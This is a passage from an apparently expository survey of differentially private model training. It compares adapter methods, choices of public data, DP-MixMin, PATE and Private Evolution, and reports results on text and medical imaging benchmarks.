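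Privately training all the weights of the smaller RoBERTa can be nearly as accurate on MNLI as training it with adapters. Yu and colleagues reached 83.5% with LoRA, and Li, Tramèr and colleagues reached 83.2% by training all the weights. Yu and colleagues had earlier reached only 53.1% when they trained all the weights with DP-SGD. They suggested that noise in every direction could make a model lose what it had learned in pretraining, whereas adapters leave most directions undisturbed. After the 83.2% result, they attributed their own low score to unsuitable settings and low numerical precision.

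The main advantage of adapters in these experiments is therefore practical. Training the larger RoBERTa with LoRA took 6.1 gigabytes of memory, compared with 27.9 for ordinary DP-SGD on all weights, and each pass through SST-2 took 271 seconds instead of 715. A developer can also keep one copy of the pretrained model and add a small file for each task.

Training fewer weights does not always help. Li, Tramèr and colleagues compared several methods of fine-tuning the smallest GPT-2 on E2E, both without privacy and at ε = 8. Prefix-tuning, which trains only extra vectors that the model processes alongside its input, did almost as well as the other methods without privacy but much worse with it.

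| Method | Weights trained | BLEU at ε = 8 | BLEU without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 125 million | 63.2 | 69.5 |
| Prefix-tuning | about 10 million | 49.3 | 68.8 |
| LoRA | about 150,000 | 63.4 | – |

### Why large models tolerated the noise

At the same noise-batch ratio, the noise vector for 125 million weights is about 29 times as long as the one for 150,000. But the first and last rows of the table have almost the same score, so the length of the noise vector is a poor predictor of how much the noise lowers the score in fine-tuning.

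A pretrained model already represents grammar and word meanings, so it needs only a small adjustment to classify film reviews. Li and colleagues found that the useful gradients in fine-tuning lie mostly in a few directions, so noise in the other directions may do little harm.

This explains why having many weights need not hurt, but larger models actually did better than smaller ones. On MNLI, privacy reduced accuracy by 4.1 points for the smaller RoBERTa and 2.4 for the larger. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-2 on DART, a table-to-text task based partly on Wikipedia.

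| GPT-2 size | BLEU at ε = 6.8 | BLEU without privacy | Privacy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 345 million weights | 42.0 | 47.1 | 5.1 |
| 774 million weights | 43.1 | 47.5 | 4.4 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 43.8 | 48.1 | 4.3 |

Li, Tramèr and colleagues found that larger models did better on seven tasks, even though they tuned the settings on the smallest model of each type. One possible reason is that larger pretrained models can learn a new task by changing their parameters in fewer directions, as earlier work without privacy found. Yu and colleagues mention this idea but do not test it under DP. Larger models may also start closer to a good solution.

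Tramèr and colleagues point out that large models have a drawback. When a model is too large to run on a phone, users must send their data to a company's server. DP protects the people whose records were used to train the model, but not the messages that users type into it. Powerful small models have since made this less of a problem.

### Newer models and other texts

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that the good results of 2021 do not hold for every model and text. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) tests private LoRA on E2E and DART with newer models, including Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. On both tasks, the 3B model scored lower than the 1B model on all five quality measures. An improved training method raised both models' scores, but the 1B model still scored higher. A larger model is therefore not automatically better under DP, although settings that suit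 the smaller model might also explain this result.

The privacy gap can also be much wider than in the early experiments. *JUMP* (2026), a study of membership inference, uses rank-1,024 LoRA to fine-tune a diffusion language model on scientific papers. This kind of model fills in missing words in several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The private runs differ only in their noise.

| | Perplexity | AUC of the best attack |
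|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 4.7 | 67.5% |
| ε = 20 | 7.1 | 52.0% |
| ε = 10 | 7.9 | 51.4% |
| ε = 1 | 18.7 | 50.2% |

The ε values are approximate because the accounting assumes randomly drawn batches, while the training used batches of a fixed size. The experiment also used the same very large adapter throughout, and a smaller one might suit private training better. Even so, going from no privacy to ε = 10 raised perplexity by about 70%, compared with 18% for DialoGPT at ε = 8. The attack was already close to random guessing at ε = 20, so lowering ε further strengthened the privacy guarantee but added little protection against this attack.

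Researchers are still changing how they train adapters. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) uses the smaller RoBERTa on the same four classification tasks, but divides the data among several participants who do not share them. Its new variant of LoRA is the most accurate at every budget from ε = 1 to ε = 3, but its lead over three older variants shrinks as ε grows, so the choice of adapter seems to matter most under strict privacy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) multiplies the adapter's effect on the model by 512, rather than the 32 used in its ordinary runs. This is meant to give the trained weights more influence without adding noise to the gradients, but it also magnifies the noise those weights have already absorbed.

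### When public and private data are nearly the same

Tramèr and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks exaggerate the value of public pretraining, because the data treated as private are often little more than another sample of the public data. For example, every CIFAR-10 class is also a class in ImageNet. A network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to recognise cats and aeroplanes from labelled photographs, so private fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 mostly teaches it to recognise them in small, blurry images.

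Abadi and colleagues pointed out that CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 have different images and classes. According to Tramèr and colleagues, later studies moved to larger public datasets and stopped discussing how much these overlap with the private data. Removing duplicates does not answer the objection, since two datasets can share no images and still show the same kinds of things in the same style. In the ImageNet experiments, any researcher can download the "private" dataset, ImageNet, while the "public" one, JFT, is available only inside Google.

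The text experiments have a similar weakness, because both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data often come from the web. Most sensitive data may differ from web text. Hospital notes or private messages could contain concepts and ways of writing that are rare online, and a model would have to learn these during fine-tuning, despite the noise added for privacy.

Differences in public data also make results hard to compare. Studies of private learning on CIFAR-10 have used all of ImageNet, 2,000 of its images, CIFAR-100 with and without labels, and a single large picture designed for pretraining. A higher score may come from better public data or a stronger pretrained network instead of a better private method. *Differentially Private Model Merging* (2026) still includes a pretraining experiment on CIFAR-10 to reflect practical use.

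### The zero-shot baseline

The overlap is easiest to see in models that need no private data. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match images with text by training on 400 million examples collected from the web, so it can classify a photograph by picking the class name that fits best. Tramèr and colleagues report that CLIP reaches 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without training on any CIFAR-10 data, which means ε = 0. This is higher than De and colleagues' 94.8% at ε = 1 and 0.4 points below their result at ε = 8.

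On ImageNet, a similar model called BASIC-L reaches 85.7% zero-shot. De and colleagues' network is less accurate than BASIC-L at ε = 1 and one point more accurate at ε = 8. Berrada and colleagues' network reaches 86.8% at ε = 1, which is 1.1 points above BASIC-L. But the models and their public data differ, so the 1.1-point gap does not measure what private training contributed. Measuring that would require testing the same model zero-shot before fine-tuning it privately.

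Even when the privacy gap is small, private fine-tuning still needs to be compared with the zero-shot model. Suppose a model scores 90% zero-shot, 91% after private fine-tuning and 92% after ordinary fine-tuning. The privacy gap is only one point, but ordinary fine-tuning gained only two points, so the noise removed half of the gain. If the zero-shot score had been 50%, the same gap would mean that private training had kept nearly all of a 42-point gain.

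When the text experiments appeared in 2021, Yu and colleagues wrote that zero-shot use performed poorly compared with fine-tuning, but that future models might narrow the difference. As pretrained models improve, private fine-tuning results from that time become less useful for deciding whether to use the sensitive data at all. Zero-shot results can also strengthen the case for private training. On one medical image task, BASIC-L's zero-shot accuracy was 59.6%, only slightly better than guessing, so private training could improve accuracy much more there.

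Some of these experiments' findings hold despite the overlap. DP-SGD adds noise to all the weights it trains, regardless of the pretraining data, so private fine-tuning of all 355 million weights in RoBERTa does disprove the belief that the noise must ruin a network of that size. Comparisons between methods that start from the same pretrained model, such as LoRA and training all the weights, are also fair. Their results may not hold for data unlike the web, though, where the useful gradients could lie in many more directions.

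Tramèr and colleagues therefore call for benchmarks built from sensitive data that researchers are allowed to use, such as medical records, emails and film ratings. The Enron emails discussed in the first section are one example, and private fine-tuning left a wide gap on them.

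## Experiments on choosing public data and using it during private training

A hospital or an email provider can rarely find public data that resemble its own records as closely as ImageNet resembles CIFAR-10. It may have to choose among several imperfect public datasets for pretraining. Or it may have only a few dozen suitable examples, which are too few for pretraining but may still help during private training.

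### Measuring how well a dataset fits

Pretraining on every candidate dataset and comparing the results is slow, and each comparison on the sensitive data uses privacy budget. Gu, Kamath and Wu (2023), in *Choosing Public Datasets for Private Machine Learning via Gradient Subspace Distance*, propose a quicker test. They take one batch of private and one batch of public examples, give both random labels, and compute each example's gradient on the same model. For each batch they find the k directions in which the gradients are strongest. The gradient subspace distance between the two sets of directions is

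√(k − cos²θ₁ − … − cos²θₖ),

where θ₁ to θₖ are the angles between them. The distance is zero if the two sets span the same space, and the developer picks the public dataset with the smallest distance.

The test suits methods that reduce noise by projecting private gradients onto directions found with public data. Gu and colleagues used one called gradient embedding perturbation (GEP). It splits each private gradient into the part along the public directions and the remainder, which a plain projection would discard. It then clips the two parts separately and adds noise to both. If the public directions fit well, the remainder is short, so it can have a small clipping norm and little noise. When they fit badly, much of the gradient ends up in the remainder, which then needs a larger clipping norm and so more noise across all the model's weights.

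The table gives their results with GEP on ChestX-ray14, a collection of about 100,000 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

| Public data | Distance | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Other images from ChestX-ray14 | 0.15 | 69.0% |
| A different chest X-ray collection | 0.36 | 66.6% |
| None (DP-SGD) | – | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.55 | 48.8% |

With CIFAR-100 as public data, the classifier did no better than guessing, and worse than with no public data. Unsuitable data did much less harm in pretraining. When Gu and colleagues trained a pretrained image model further on CIFAR-100 before private fine-tuning, AUC was 70.8%, against 70.9% without the extra step. A few suitable images can help when used for this extra pretraining. On a collection of 10,000 skin lesion photographs, treating 300 as public raised AUC from 85.4% to 87.1%.

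For private training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 was unexpectedly closer by this distance than a public sample of CIFAR-10 itself, and it also gave higher accuracy (58.6% against 57.6%). Using a network with only 30,000 weights usually gave the same ranking of datasets as using large ones, so the test needs little compute. The small network misordered one pair for the skin lesions, placing CIFAR-100 ahead of chest X-rays although the largest model did better with the X-rays.

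Each of these comparisons involves only three or four public datasets, so the evidence is better for ruling out a bad source than for choosing between similar ones. Gu and colleagues also computed every distance without privacy protection, so the stated ε does not cover what that step leaks. They argue that using one batch of private data leaks about as little as the usual tuning of settings, and they describe a private version but did not test it.

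### Selecting passages from one corpus

A large text corpus contains some passages that resemble the sensitive data and many that do not. Yu, Gopi and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Pre-training for Private Fine-tuning*, pick out the similar ones:

1. Train a classifier with DP to tell private passages from random public ones, using five public passages for each private one.
2. Score every public passage with the classifier and keep those that look most like private text.
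3. Pretrain a new language model on the selected passages without noise.
4. Fine-tune it privately on the sensitive data.

Pretraining now depends on the sensitive data, but only through the classifier that chose the text. Because that classifier already satisfies DP, pretraining counts as post-processing, and only classifier training and fine-tuning use privacy budget. On the Enron emails, the classifier alone has an ε of 0.7, partly because the added public passages make its training set six times as large, so each email enters a batch less often. To keep the total at ε = 7.3 for each sequence of 256 tokens, Yu, Gopi and colleagues only had to raise the fine-tuning noise multiplier from 1.00 to 1.03.

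They selected public data from OpenWebText, a corpus of about 4 billion tokens, and measured how often the final model correctly predicted the next word of an email.

| Weights | Random passages | Selected passages |
|---|---|---|
| 21 million | 32.8% | 33.8% |
| 82 million | 36.5% | 37.5% |
| 124 million | 37.2% | 38.4% |
| 355 million | 38.4% | 39.4% |

A gain of one point is small, but it lets the model with 82 million weights match one 50% larger, which matters for a program that suggests words while people type. Training on the private emails also helped, as these models did better than a much larger GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, used zero-shot.

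The gain from selecting public data depends on how much the public corpus differs from the private task. On film reviews at ε = 4, pretraining on a selected subset of Wikipedia and books raised accuracy by about four points over pretraining on all of it. On MNLI, whose sentences are more like Wikipedia's, selection added less than two points.

The table compares equal amounts of public text, but a developer could also pretrain on the whole corpus. The smallest model learned no more from all of OpenWebText than from a random 15% of it, so that model loses nothing by pretraining on only a selected part. The largest model can use the extra text, and Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* that it did as well with the full corpus as with the selected part.

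### Learning a mixture of sources

Chen, Afonja and colleagues propose a different method, DP-MixMin, for developers with several public datasets. It learns what share of the pretraining examples to draw from each dataset. Developers usually draw equal shares. They could also try random mixtures, but the number of mixtures needed to come close to the best one grows exponentially with the number of datasets, and each mixture requires training a model and testing it on the sensitive data.

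DP-MixMin avoids this by training a separate proxy model on each public dataset. In the ideal case, where each proxy predicts as well as its data allow and the datasets contain the same kinds of inputs, a model trained on a mixture makes the same predictions as an average of the proxies weighted by each dataset's share. The method can therefore evaluate a mixture without training a model on it.

Suppose two datasets have equal shares, and their proxies give the correct label of a private example probabilities of 90% and 30%, which average to 60%. If the loss is minus the logarithm of this average, its gradient is −0.9/0.6 = −1.5 for the first share and −0.3/0.6 = −0.5 for the second, so a gradient descent step favours the first dataset. As in DP-SGD, the program clips this pair of numbers for each private example, sums the clipped pairs and adds noise. It then updates the shares and rescales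 them to sum to one. With 14 datasets, the noise affects 14 numbers instead of millions of weights, and the loss is convex.

The developer then pretrains a new model on the learned mixture and fine-tunes it privately. Both the mixing and the fine-tuning need sensitive data. If each satisfied ε = 1 and used all the data, the basic composition rule would give a total ε of 2. DP-MixMin instead splits the sensitive data into two parts, so Anna's record is in only one of them. If it is in the part used for mixing, it can affect the final model only through the noisy shares, and everything after them is post-processing. If it is in the part used for fine-tuning, the shares do not depend on it. In both cases the total ε for her record is 1, by a rule called parallel composition. When the privacy unit is a person, all of that person's data must go into the same part.

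Splitting the data saves privacy budget but leaves less data for each step, and the two effects roughly cancel. Privacy noise is approximately proportional to 1/(εn), where n is the number of examples, so learning the shares from 10% of the data at ε = 1 is about as noisy as learning them from all the data at ε = 0.1. Chen, Afonja and colleagues also tried learning the shares from all the data at ε = 0.1, then fine-tuning on all the data with the remaining ε = 0.9, and neither approach was consistently better.

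#### Chest X-rays

The main image experiment again used the NIH chest X-rays as the sensitive data, with a separate classifier for each of 14 conditions. The public data came from CheXpert, another collection of patients' X-rays. A later section examines whether it should count as public. The experiment treated each of CheXpert's own 14 labels as a separate source. The table gives the AUC averaged over the 14 NIH conditions.

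| Pretraining | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-MixMin | 70.7% | 71.9% | 72.9% |
| Equal shares | 67.0% | 68.7% | 70.1% |
| Best of several random mixtures | 66.7% | 68.4% | 69.8% |
| None | 63.6% | 65.6% | 67.5% |

DP-MixMin's largest gain in AUC over equal shares was 3.7 percentage points. With MIMIC-CXR, a third X-ray collection, as public data, its largest gain was 3.3 points. It achieved these gains although it kept 10% of the NIH training data out of fine-tuning.

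Nearly a third of the 0.037 gain comes from a single condition, an enlarged heart, for which AUC rose from 71.0% to 87.2%. CheXpert has a label for the same condition, so giving every source an equal share had diluted a very relevant one with 13 others. Finding the matching label can't be the whole explanation, because AUC also rose by five points for emphysema, which has no counterpart in CheXpert.

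Gradient subspace distance is no use in this setting. It assigns random labels to the examples, so it cannot distinguish between sources that share the same images.

#### Emails and mathematics

The Enron experiment protected all the emails of each of 148 senders. The public data were 16 sources from the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Chen, Afonja and colleagues pretrained a GPT-2 with 355 million weights on the mixture, starting from random weights, and privately fine-tuned its last layers. At ε = 1, perplexity was 16.78 with DP-MixMin and 19.88 with equal shares. Equal shares gave 18.24 even at ε = 5, so a better mixture was worth more than this much looser budget. (Chua and colleagues' perplexities on Enron are not comparable, since they used a different model and selection of emails.)

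Learning the shares for this result used 30% of the sensitive data. With 10%, which was only 12 senders, perplexity averaged 17.97, but its standard deviation over three runs was 2.72, more than the gain over equal shares.

On OpenWebMath, a set of web pages about mathematics, DP-MixMin lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.22 at ε = 1. With equal shares, perplexity hardly changed between ε = 1 and ε = 5, even though ε = 5 requires less noise. What that model had learned before private training therefore seems to have limited it more than the noise did.

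#### Limits of the method

The shares need noise because even 14 percentages can reveal whether a particular example was in the private data. Chen, Afonja and colleagues attacked the X-ray shares by running the method thousands of times with and without a chosen example. Without noise, they found that ε was at least 5.6 in the worst case. With noise set for ε = 1, the lower bound they found was no higher than 0.13.

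The stated ε may be incomplete, because the experimenters chose how long to pretrain the X-ray models by checking AUC on held-out NIH images, and the accounting does not appear to include that choice. The method also takes a lot of computing, because it requires training the proxies and then a new pretraining run. The X-ray experiments used about 20,000 GPU hours in total, although training the proxies for one pass instead of six made little difference.

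A more important limit is that all the models began from random weights. Most developers would start from a strong pretrained model, and nobody has shown that the mixture matters as much in that case. Public tables of records also often have different columns from the private table, which breaks the assumption of shared inputs.

### Public loss as a guide for private steps

Public examples can also shape the steps of private training. *Public Data-Assisted Mirror Descent for Private Model Training* (Amid, Ganesh and colleagues, 2021) uses the loss on public data to set how far each step goes in each direction. Ordinary gradient descent measures the length of a step the same way in all directions. Mirror descent instead derives this measure from a chosen function, here the public loss, so a move that raises the public loss quickly counts as a long one.

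If the public loss is quadratic, the method divides the noisy gradient in each direction by the curvature there. Noise raises the loss in proportion to the curvature times the square of the random move it causes. In a direction with curvature 100, dividing the move by 100 therefore reduces this increase by a factor of 10,000. The useful part of the gradient shrinks as well, but it tends to be large to begin with in directions with high curvature.

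Exact mirror descent is too slow for neural networks, so Amid and colleagues approximate it with a weighted average of the noisy private gradient and the gradient of the public examples. Bu and colleagues combine the two kinds of data the same way, as do Lowy and colleagues. The public examples thus continue to influence training after pretraining ends.

Amid and colleagues compared the method with DP-SGD starting from a model pretrained on the same public data, to separate its benefit from that of pretraining. With 4% of each training set treated as public, test loss was more than 5% lower than with this baseline on CIFAR-10 and 7% lower on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. On Stack Overflow posts, with the user as the privacy unit and only 0.03% of users treated as public, next-word accuracy was 0.57 percentage points higher. These improvements are modest, and the conditions were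 favourable because the public examples came from the same source as the private ones. A developer might obtain such data from users who agree to share theirs.

### A few labelled examples of the task

AdaMix, which Golatkar, Achille and colleagues introduced in *Mixed Differential Privacy in Computer Vision*, needs even fewer public examples but requires labels for the private task. Its developers trained a linear classifier on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and assumed two or five public images for each class. The algorithm is:

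1. Train the classifier on the public images without noise.
2. At each private step, set the clipping norm to the 90th percentile of the public gradients' lengths.
3. Clip the private gradients, project them onto the main directions of the public gradient, and add noise.
4. Add the public gradient and update the weights.

The table compares the accuracy of AdaMix with that of training on the public images alone and of treating all the images as private.

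| Dataset (public images per class) | Public images only | All private, ε = 3 | AdaMix, ε = 1 | AdaMix, ε = 3 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers (2) | 59.8% | 18.6% | 60.5% | 63.9% | 87.7% |
| Birds (2) | 36.0% | 18.4% | 36.4% | 40.9% | 68.0% |
| Dog breeds (2) | 83.4% | 84.1% | 84.6% | 87.3% | 89.9% |
| Indoor scenes (5) | 56.4% | 57.0% | 59.5% | 67.0% | 74.8% |
| Cats and dogs (5) | 87.2% | 87.6% | 88.5% | 90.5% | 92.8% |
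| Varied objects (5) | 75.1% | 72.9% | 76.3% | 79.2% | 85.4% |

On the flower dataset, training on only two labelled public images per class gave far higher accuracy than training privately on the whole private set at ε = 3. Across all six datasets, using only the public images beat treating every image as private at ε = 1, but at ε = 3 private training was slightly ahead on three of them. Golatkar and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that using only the public images always does better.

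AdaMix beats both alternatives throughout. Its average lead over using the public images alone is about five points at ε = 3 but only 1.3 points at ε = 1, a small gain for using the sensitive data. Starting from the classifier trained on public images, the simplest use of them, gave most of the benefit. Adaptive clipping helped less, and the projection helped least.

The public images need not match the private ones exactly. In a test with photographs and paintings of the same objects, AdaMix still improved on a classifier trained only on public images of a different kind from the private ones. A developer without labelled public images can use CLIP to start from the class names. On the indoor scenes, this worked better than starting from zero but worse than starting from a few labelled images.

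### Rescaling gradients by curvature

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent*, need no labelled examples of the private task. They use a few public images to estimate a matrix F, which describes how strongly a small change of the weights in each direction alters the model's predictions. Each private update is then

−(η/B) · F^(−1/2) · [ sum of clipped F^(−1/2)g + noise ],

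where g is one example's gradient, η the learning rate and B the batch size. The first multiplication by F^(−1/2) evens out the gradients before clipping, much as Cao and colleagues even out the data. The second turns the result back into a change of the weights. F comes from public data, so the privacy accounting is the same as for DP-SGD.

For a network with a million weights, F would have a trillion entries, so Li, Chen and colleagues approximate each layer's part of F by combining two much smaller matrices, which they can estimate from few images. They also set a minimum for the curvature, because dividing by it where the loss is almost flat magnifies the noise enormously. Without a minimum, training broke down within a few steps.

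On UTKFace, a set of face photographs, the method reached 69.29% accuracy at ε = 2 with 50 public images and 70.0% with 500. The table compares the 500-image result with other methods that used the same images. The public images were random pictures from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, not from UTKFace.

| Use of the public images | Accuracy on UTKFace, ε = 2 |
|---|---|
| None (DP-SGD) | 65.0% |
| Pretraining | 65.5% |
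| Projection with a separate remainder (GEP) | 67.9% |
| A separate scale for each weight (AdaDPS) | 68.5% |
| Natural gradient | 70.0% |

General information about curvature therefore seems to transfer between quite different pictures. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that DP makes this easier, because the noise hides the fine detail for which the public images would give wrong estimates. Consistent with this, the advantage over DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 shrank as the noise fell, from 2.6 points at ε = 1 to 0.7 points at ε = 8.

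The comparison with pretraining is not entirely fair, because 500 images are far too few to pretrain on and a developer who can use 500 ImageNet photographs can normally use all of them. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, the natural gradient method reached 60.8% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for De and colleagues, who pretrained on ImageNet, and 72.3% for Tang and colleagues, who used synthetic images and no public photographs. Rescaling might improve a well-pretrained network, but these experiments did not test this.

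The method also needs fewer steps, though each step takes almost three times as long. To match the best accuracy of the pretrained DP-SGD model on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, it took 340 steps instead of 3,400 and 3.8 hours instead of 12.8. On CIFAR-10 it saved more than half the steps but no time.

Estimating F from the sensitive data instead, using 20% of the privacy budget, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 67.8% to 56.1% at ε = 2. The synthetic noise images in *DP-KFC* are a more promising replacement when there is no public data.

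### PATE: labels from a noisy vote

All the methods so far add noise to gradients. PATE, short for private aggregation of teacher ensembles, adds it to votes instead. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. It needs public inputs but no labels for them:

1. Divide the sensitive data into many separate parts and train one model, a teacher, on each part without noise.
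2. Show a public input to all the teachers and count their votes for each class.
3. Add noise to the counts and label the input with the class that comes out on top.
4. Train a new model, the student, on the public inputs labelled in this way, and release only the student.

Anna's record is in one teacher's data, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 240 of 250 teachers vote for "7" and 10 for "1". Noise with a typical size of 20 votes will almost never change the result, and neither will Anna. Such a clear vote reveals very little about any one record, and PATE's accounting charges less for it than for a close one. (Because this calculation uses the actual votes, the resulting ε itself contains some information about the sensitive data.)

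Each label uses privacy budget, but training the student on the labels is post-processing and uses none, so the student can be any kind of network and train for any length of time. It can also learn from public inputs that the teachers never labelled. With 250 teachers and only 100 labels, Papernot and colleagues reached 98.0% accuracy on the MNIST digits at ε = 2.04, against 99.2% without privacy. On SVHN, 1,000 labels gave 90.7% at ε = 8.19, against 92.8% without privacy.

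These tasks are favourable because a teacher can learn to read digits from a few hundred examples. Dividing CIFAR-10 among 250 teachers would leave each with 200 images. Using fewer teachers would give each more data, but each vote would then count for more, so the noise would have to be larger relative to the total number of votes. Golatkar and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the number of parts the data must be split into for a meaningful privacy guarantee may be too large for image datasets. In both experiments, the public inputs also came from the test set of the same dataset, so they matched the private data almost perfectly.

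### Private Evolution: votes on synthetic data

Private Evolution needs no public dataset at all, only access to a generative model that somebody else has trained. Lin, Gopi and colleagues (2023) introduced it for images in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1*. The algorithm repeats a simple cycle:

1. Ask the public model for a set of random images.
2. Let each private image vote for the synthetic image most similar to it, as judged by the features of another public network.
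3. Add noise to the vote counts and set small counts to zero.
4. Draw images in proportion to their noisy counts and ask the public model for variations of them.
5. Return to the second step with the new images.

Each private image contributes one vote per round, so adding or removing it changes one count by one. The noise depends on the number of rounds and the privacy budget but not on the size of the generative model, whose weights never change. The developer can therefore use a commercial model through its ordinary interface, and the model's owner never receives the private images. After the last round, anyone can train any model on the synthetic images without using more of the privacy budget.

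Lin and colleagues used a generator trained on ImageNet to produce synthetic versions of CIFAR-10 with a Fréchet inception distance of at most 7.9 at ε = 0.67. This distance compares the statistics of two sets of images, and lower is better. The best earlier method, which fine-tuned a generator with DP-SGD, needed ε = 32 for similar quality.

The votes can only select from images the public model can generate. The CIFAR-10 test barely tests this limit, because of the overlap with ImageNet discussed in the previous section. If the generator had never learned to produce anything like a certain medical scan, the votes could only select the least bad of many poor imitations. DP-SGD can, at least in principle, teach a model something new, because it can change the model's weights.

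### What each method requires

The methods differ most in what a developer must already have.

| Method | Labels on the public data | Similarity to the sensitive data | Public data in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective pretraining | None | Some similar passages in a large corpus | About 4 billion tokens |
| DP-MixMin | For classifiers, but other classes will do | At least one relevant source | 14 X-ray labels or 16 text sources |
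| Mirror descent | Those of the private task | Same source | 0.03% to 4% of the training data |
| AdaMix | Those of the private task | Same classes, some shift tolerated | 2 to 5 images per class |
| Natural gradient | None for the private task | Low | 50 to 5,000 images |
| PATE | None | Same kind of input | Thousands of images |
| Private Evolution | None | The generator must be able to imitate the data | None, only a public model |

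The natural gradient method works with public images that are not very similar to the private data because it uses them only to estimate the rough shape of the loss surface. The model learns everything else from noisy gradients, so its accuracy is far below that of a well-pretrained network. AdaMix and PATE gain much more from each public example, but the examples must be similar to the private data, and collecting them may be the hardest part when that data involves rare diseases or private messages.

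A developer can combine several of these methods, for instance by pretraining on a learned mixture and then using public gradients during fine-tuning. The public gradients would require none of the privacy budget, but a second method that uses the sensitive data would need a share of the budget or a separate part of the data. The Enron experiment had only 148 senders, which leaves little data to divide.

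## Tests on medical images and other data unlike the web

A hospital may have no public data more similar to its scans than ordinary photographs. Whether pretraining a network on photographs still helps depends on what pretraining contributes.

Pretraining can raise a private model's score in two ways. It may improve both private and non-private models, for instance when the sensitive dataset is too small to learn good features from. It may also make the model less vulnerable to the noise that private training adds, which narrows the gap between private and non-private scores. Separating the two effects requires four training runs on the same data, starting from random weights and from pretrained weights, each with and without privacy.

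### Chest X-rays and retinal photographs

Mokhtari and colleagues made these four runs on two medical datasets. CheXpert contains 224,316 chest X-rays from 64,540 patients, and the task is to detect five conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. EyePACS has 35,126 training photographs of the retina, graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic damage. The network was a 28-layer Wide-ResNet, and the public data were ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Private training used batches of 1,024 images and 20 passes through the data. The table gives the AUC when all layers were trained.

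| Dataset | Starting weights | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Random | 76.90% | 78.68% | 87.31% |
| CheXpert | ImageNet | 78.46% | 82.62% | 87.62% |
| EyePACS | Random | 55.45% | 57.65% | 61.97% |
| EyePACS | ImageNet | 69.34% | 80.78% | 83.61% |

On CheXpert, pretraining on photographs adds only 0.3 points without privacy, so almost all of its gain under privacy narrows the privacy gap. Under the loose budget of ε = 8, it adds 3.9 points and narrows the gap from 8.6 points to 5.0, recovering about two fifths of the loss. Under the strict budget of ε = 1, it adds 1.6 points and narrows the gap from 10.4 points to 9.2, recovering about an eighth.

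On CIFAR-10 the pattern was the opposite, and De and colleagues' ImageNet pretraining helped most at ε = 1. This is probably because ImageNet already covers the CIFAR-10 classes, whereas for X-rays the network still has to change its features using noisy gradients.

On EyePACS, pretraining adds 21.6 points without privacy and 23.1 points at ε = 8, so nearly all of its benefit also appears without privacy. EyePACS is about a sixth the size of CheXpert, and 20 passes through it amount to fewer than 700 training steps, which is very little for a network that starts from random weights. Even without privacy, the network trained from random weights did worse than a linear classifier on hand-designed ScatterNet features (62.0% against 69.7%). With a better-trained baseline, the measured gain from pretraining would probably be smaller.

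The EyePACS results also show that the privacy gap can mislead on its own. At ε = 1, pretraining raises AUC by 13.9 points but also widens the gap from 6.5 points to 14.3. The gap is smaller without pretraining because the randomly initialized network learns little even without noise, so adding noise cannot lower its AUC by much.

#### Zero-shot results and frozen features

Zero-shot use is not a practical alternative on either dataset. The larger of two CLIP models that Mokhtari and colleagues tested, trained on two billion captioned web images, had an AUC of only 59.11% on CheXpert and 50.73% on EyePACS. They compare this with a zero-shot accuracy of 99.75% on CIFAR-10, but that number is probably an AUC, because they list values of about 99.75 for privately trained CLIP classifiers on CIFAR-10, with about 94.5 in brackets, which looks like the accuracy.

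Features learned from photographs fit X-rays poorly unless the network can adapt them. A linear classifier trained without privacy on the Wide-ResNet's frozen features, which were learned from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, reached an AUC of 75.9% on CheXpert. Features made without photographs did better, with 78.9% for ScatterNet and 77.5% for features learned from Tang and colleagues' synthetic images. The low resolution of the ImageNet images may be part of the reason.

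CLIP's features did better, but a ScatterNet could still match them on CheXpert. After tuning at ε = 3, a small network on ScatterNet features reached 82.2%, and the best classifier on CLIP features reached 82.0%. On EyePACS the ScatterNet did much worse, reaching 66.7% against 73.1% for CLIP features and 79.2% for the fully fine-tuned Wide-ResNet. Mokhtari and colleagues suggest that EyePACS has too few images for the large number of ScatterNet features.

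Training techniques did not carry over reliably either. De and colleagues had gained seven points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 by averaging gradients over several altered copies of each image. The same technique generally helped on CheXpert but generally hurt on EyePACS. Larger batches had similarly mixed results, probably because they leave too few training steps when the number of passes through a small dataset is fixed.

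### A much smaller gap on the same X-rays

Berrada and colleagues obtained far better private results on CheXpert, also using ordinary photographs as public data. They pretrained a network with 72 million weights on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned all its layers with batches of 4,096. They repeated the experiment on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,000 chest X-rays, using all 14 labels.

| Dataset | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
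|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 86.34% | 89.24% | 89.97% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 76.40% | 79.53% | 81.14% |

The privacy gap at ε = 8 is 0.7 points on CheXpert and 1.6 on MIMIC-CXR. The MIMIC-CXR figure is more reliable because that test set has about 32,000 images and CheXpert's has only 668. At ε = 1, the gaps are 3.6 and 4.7 points.

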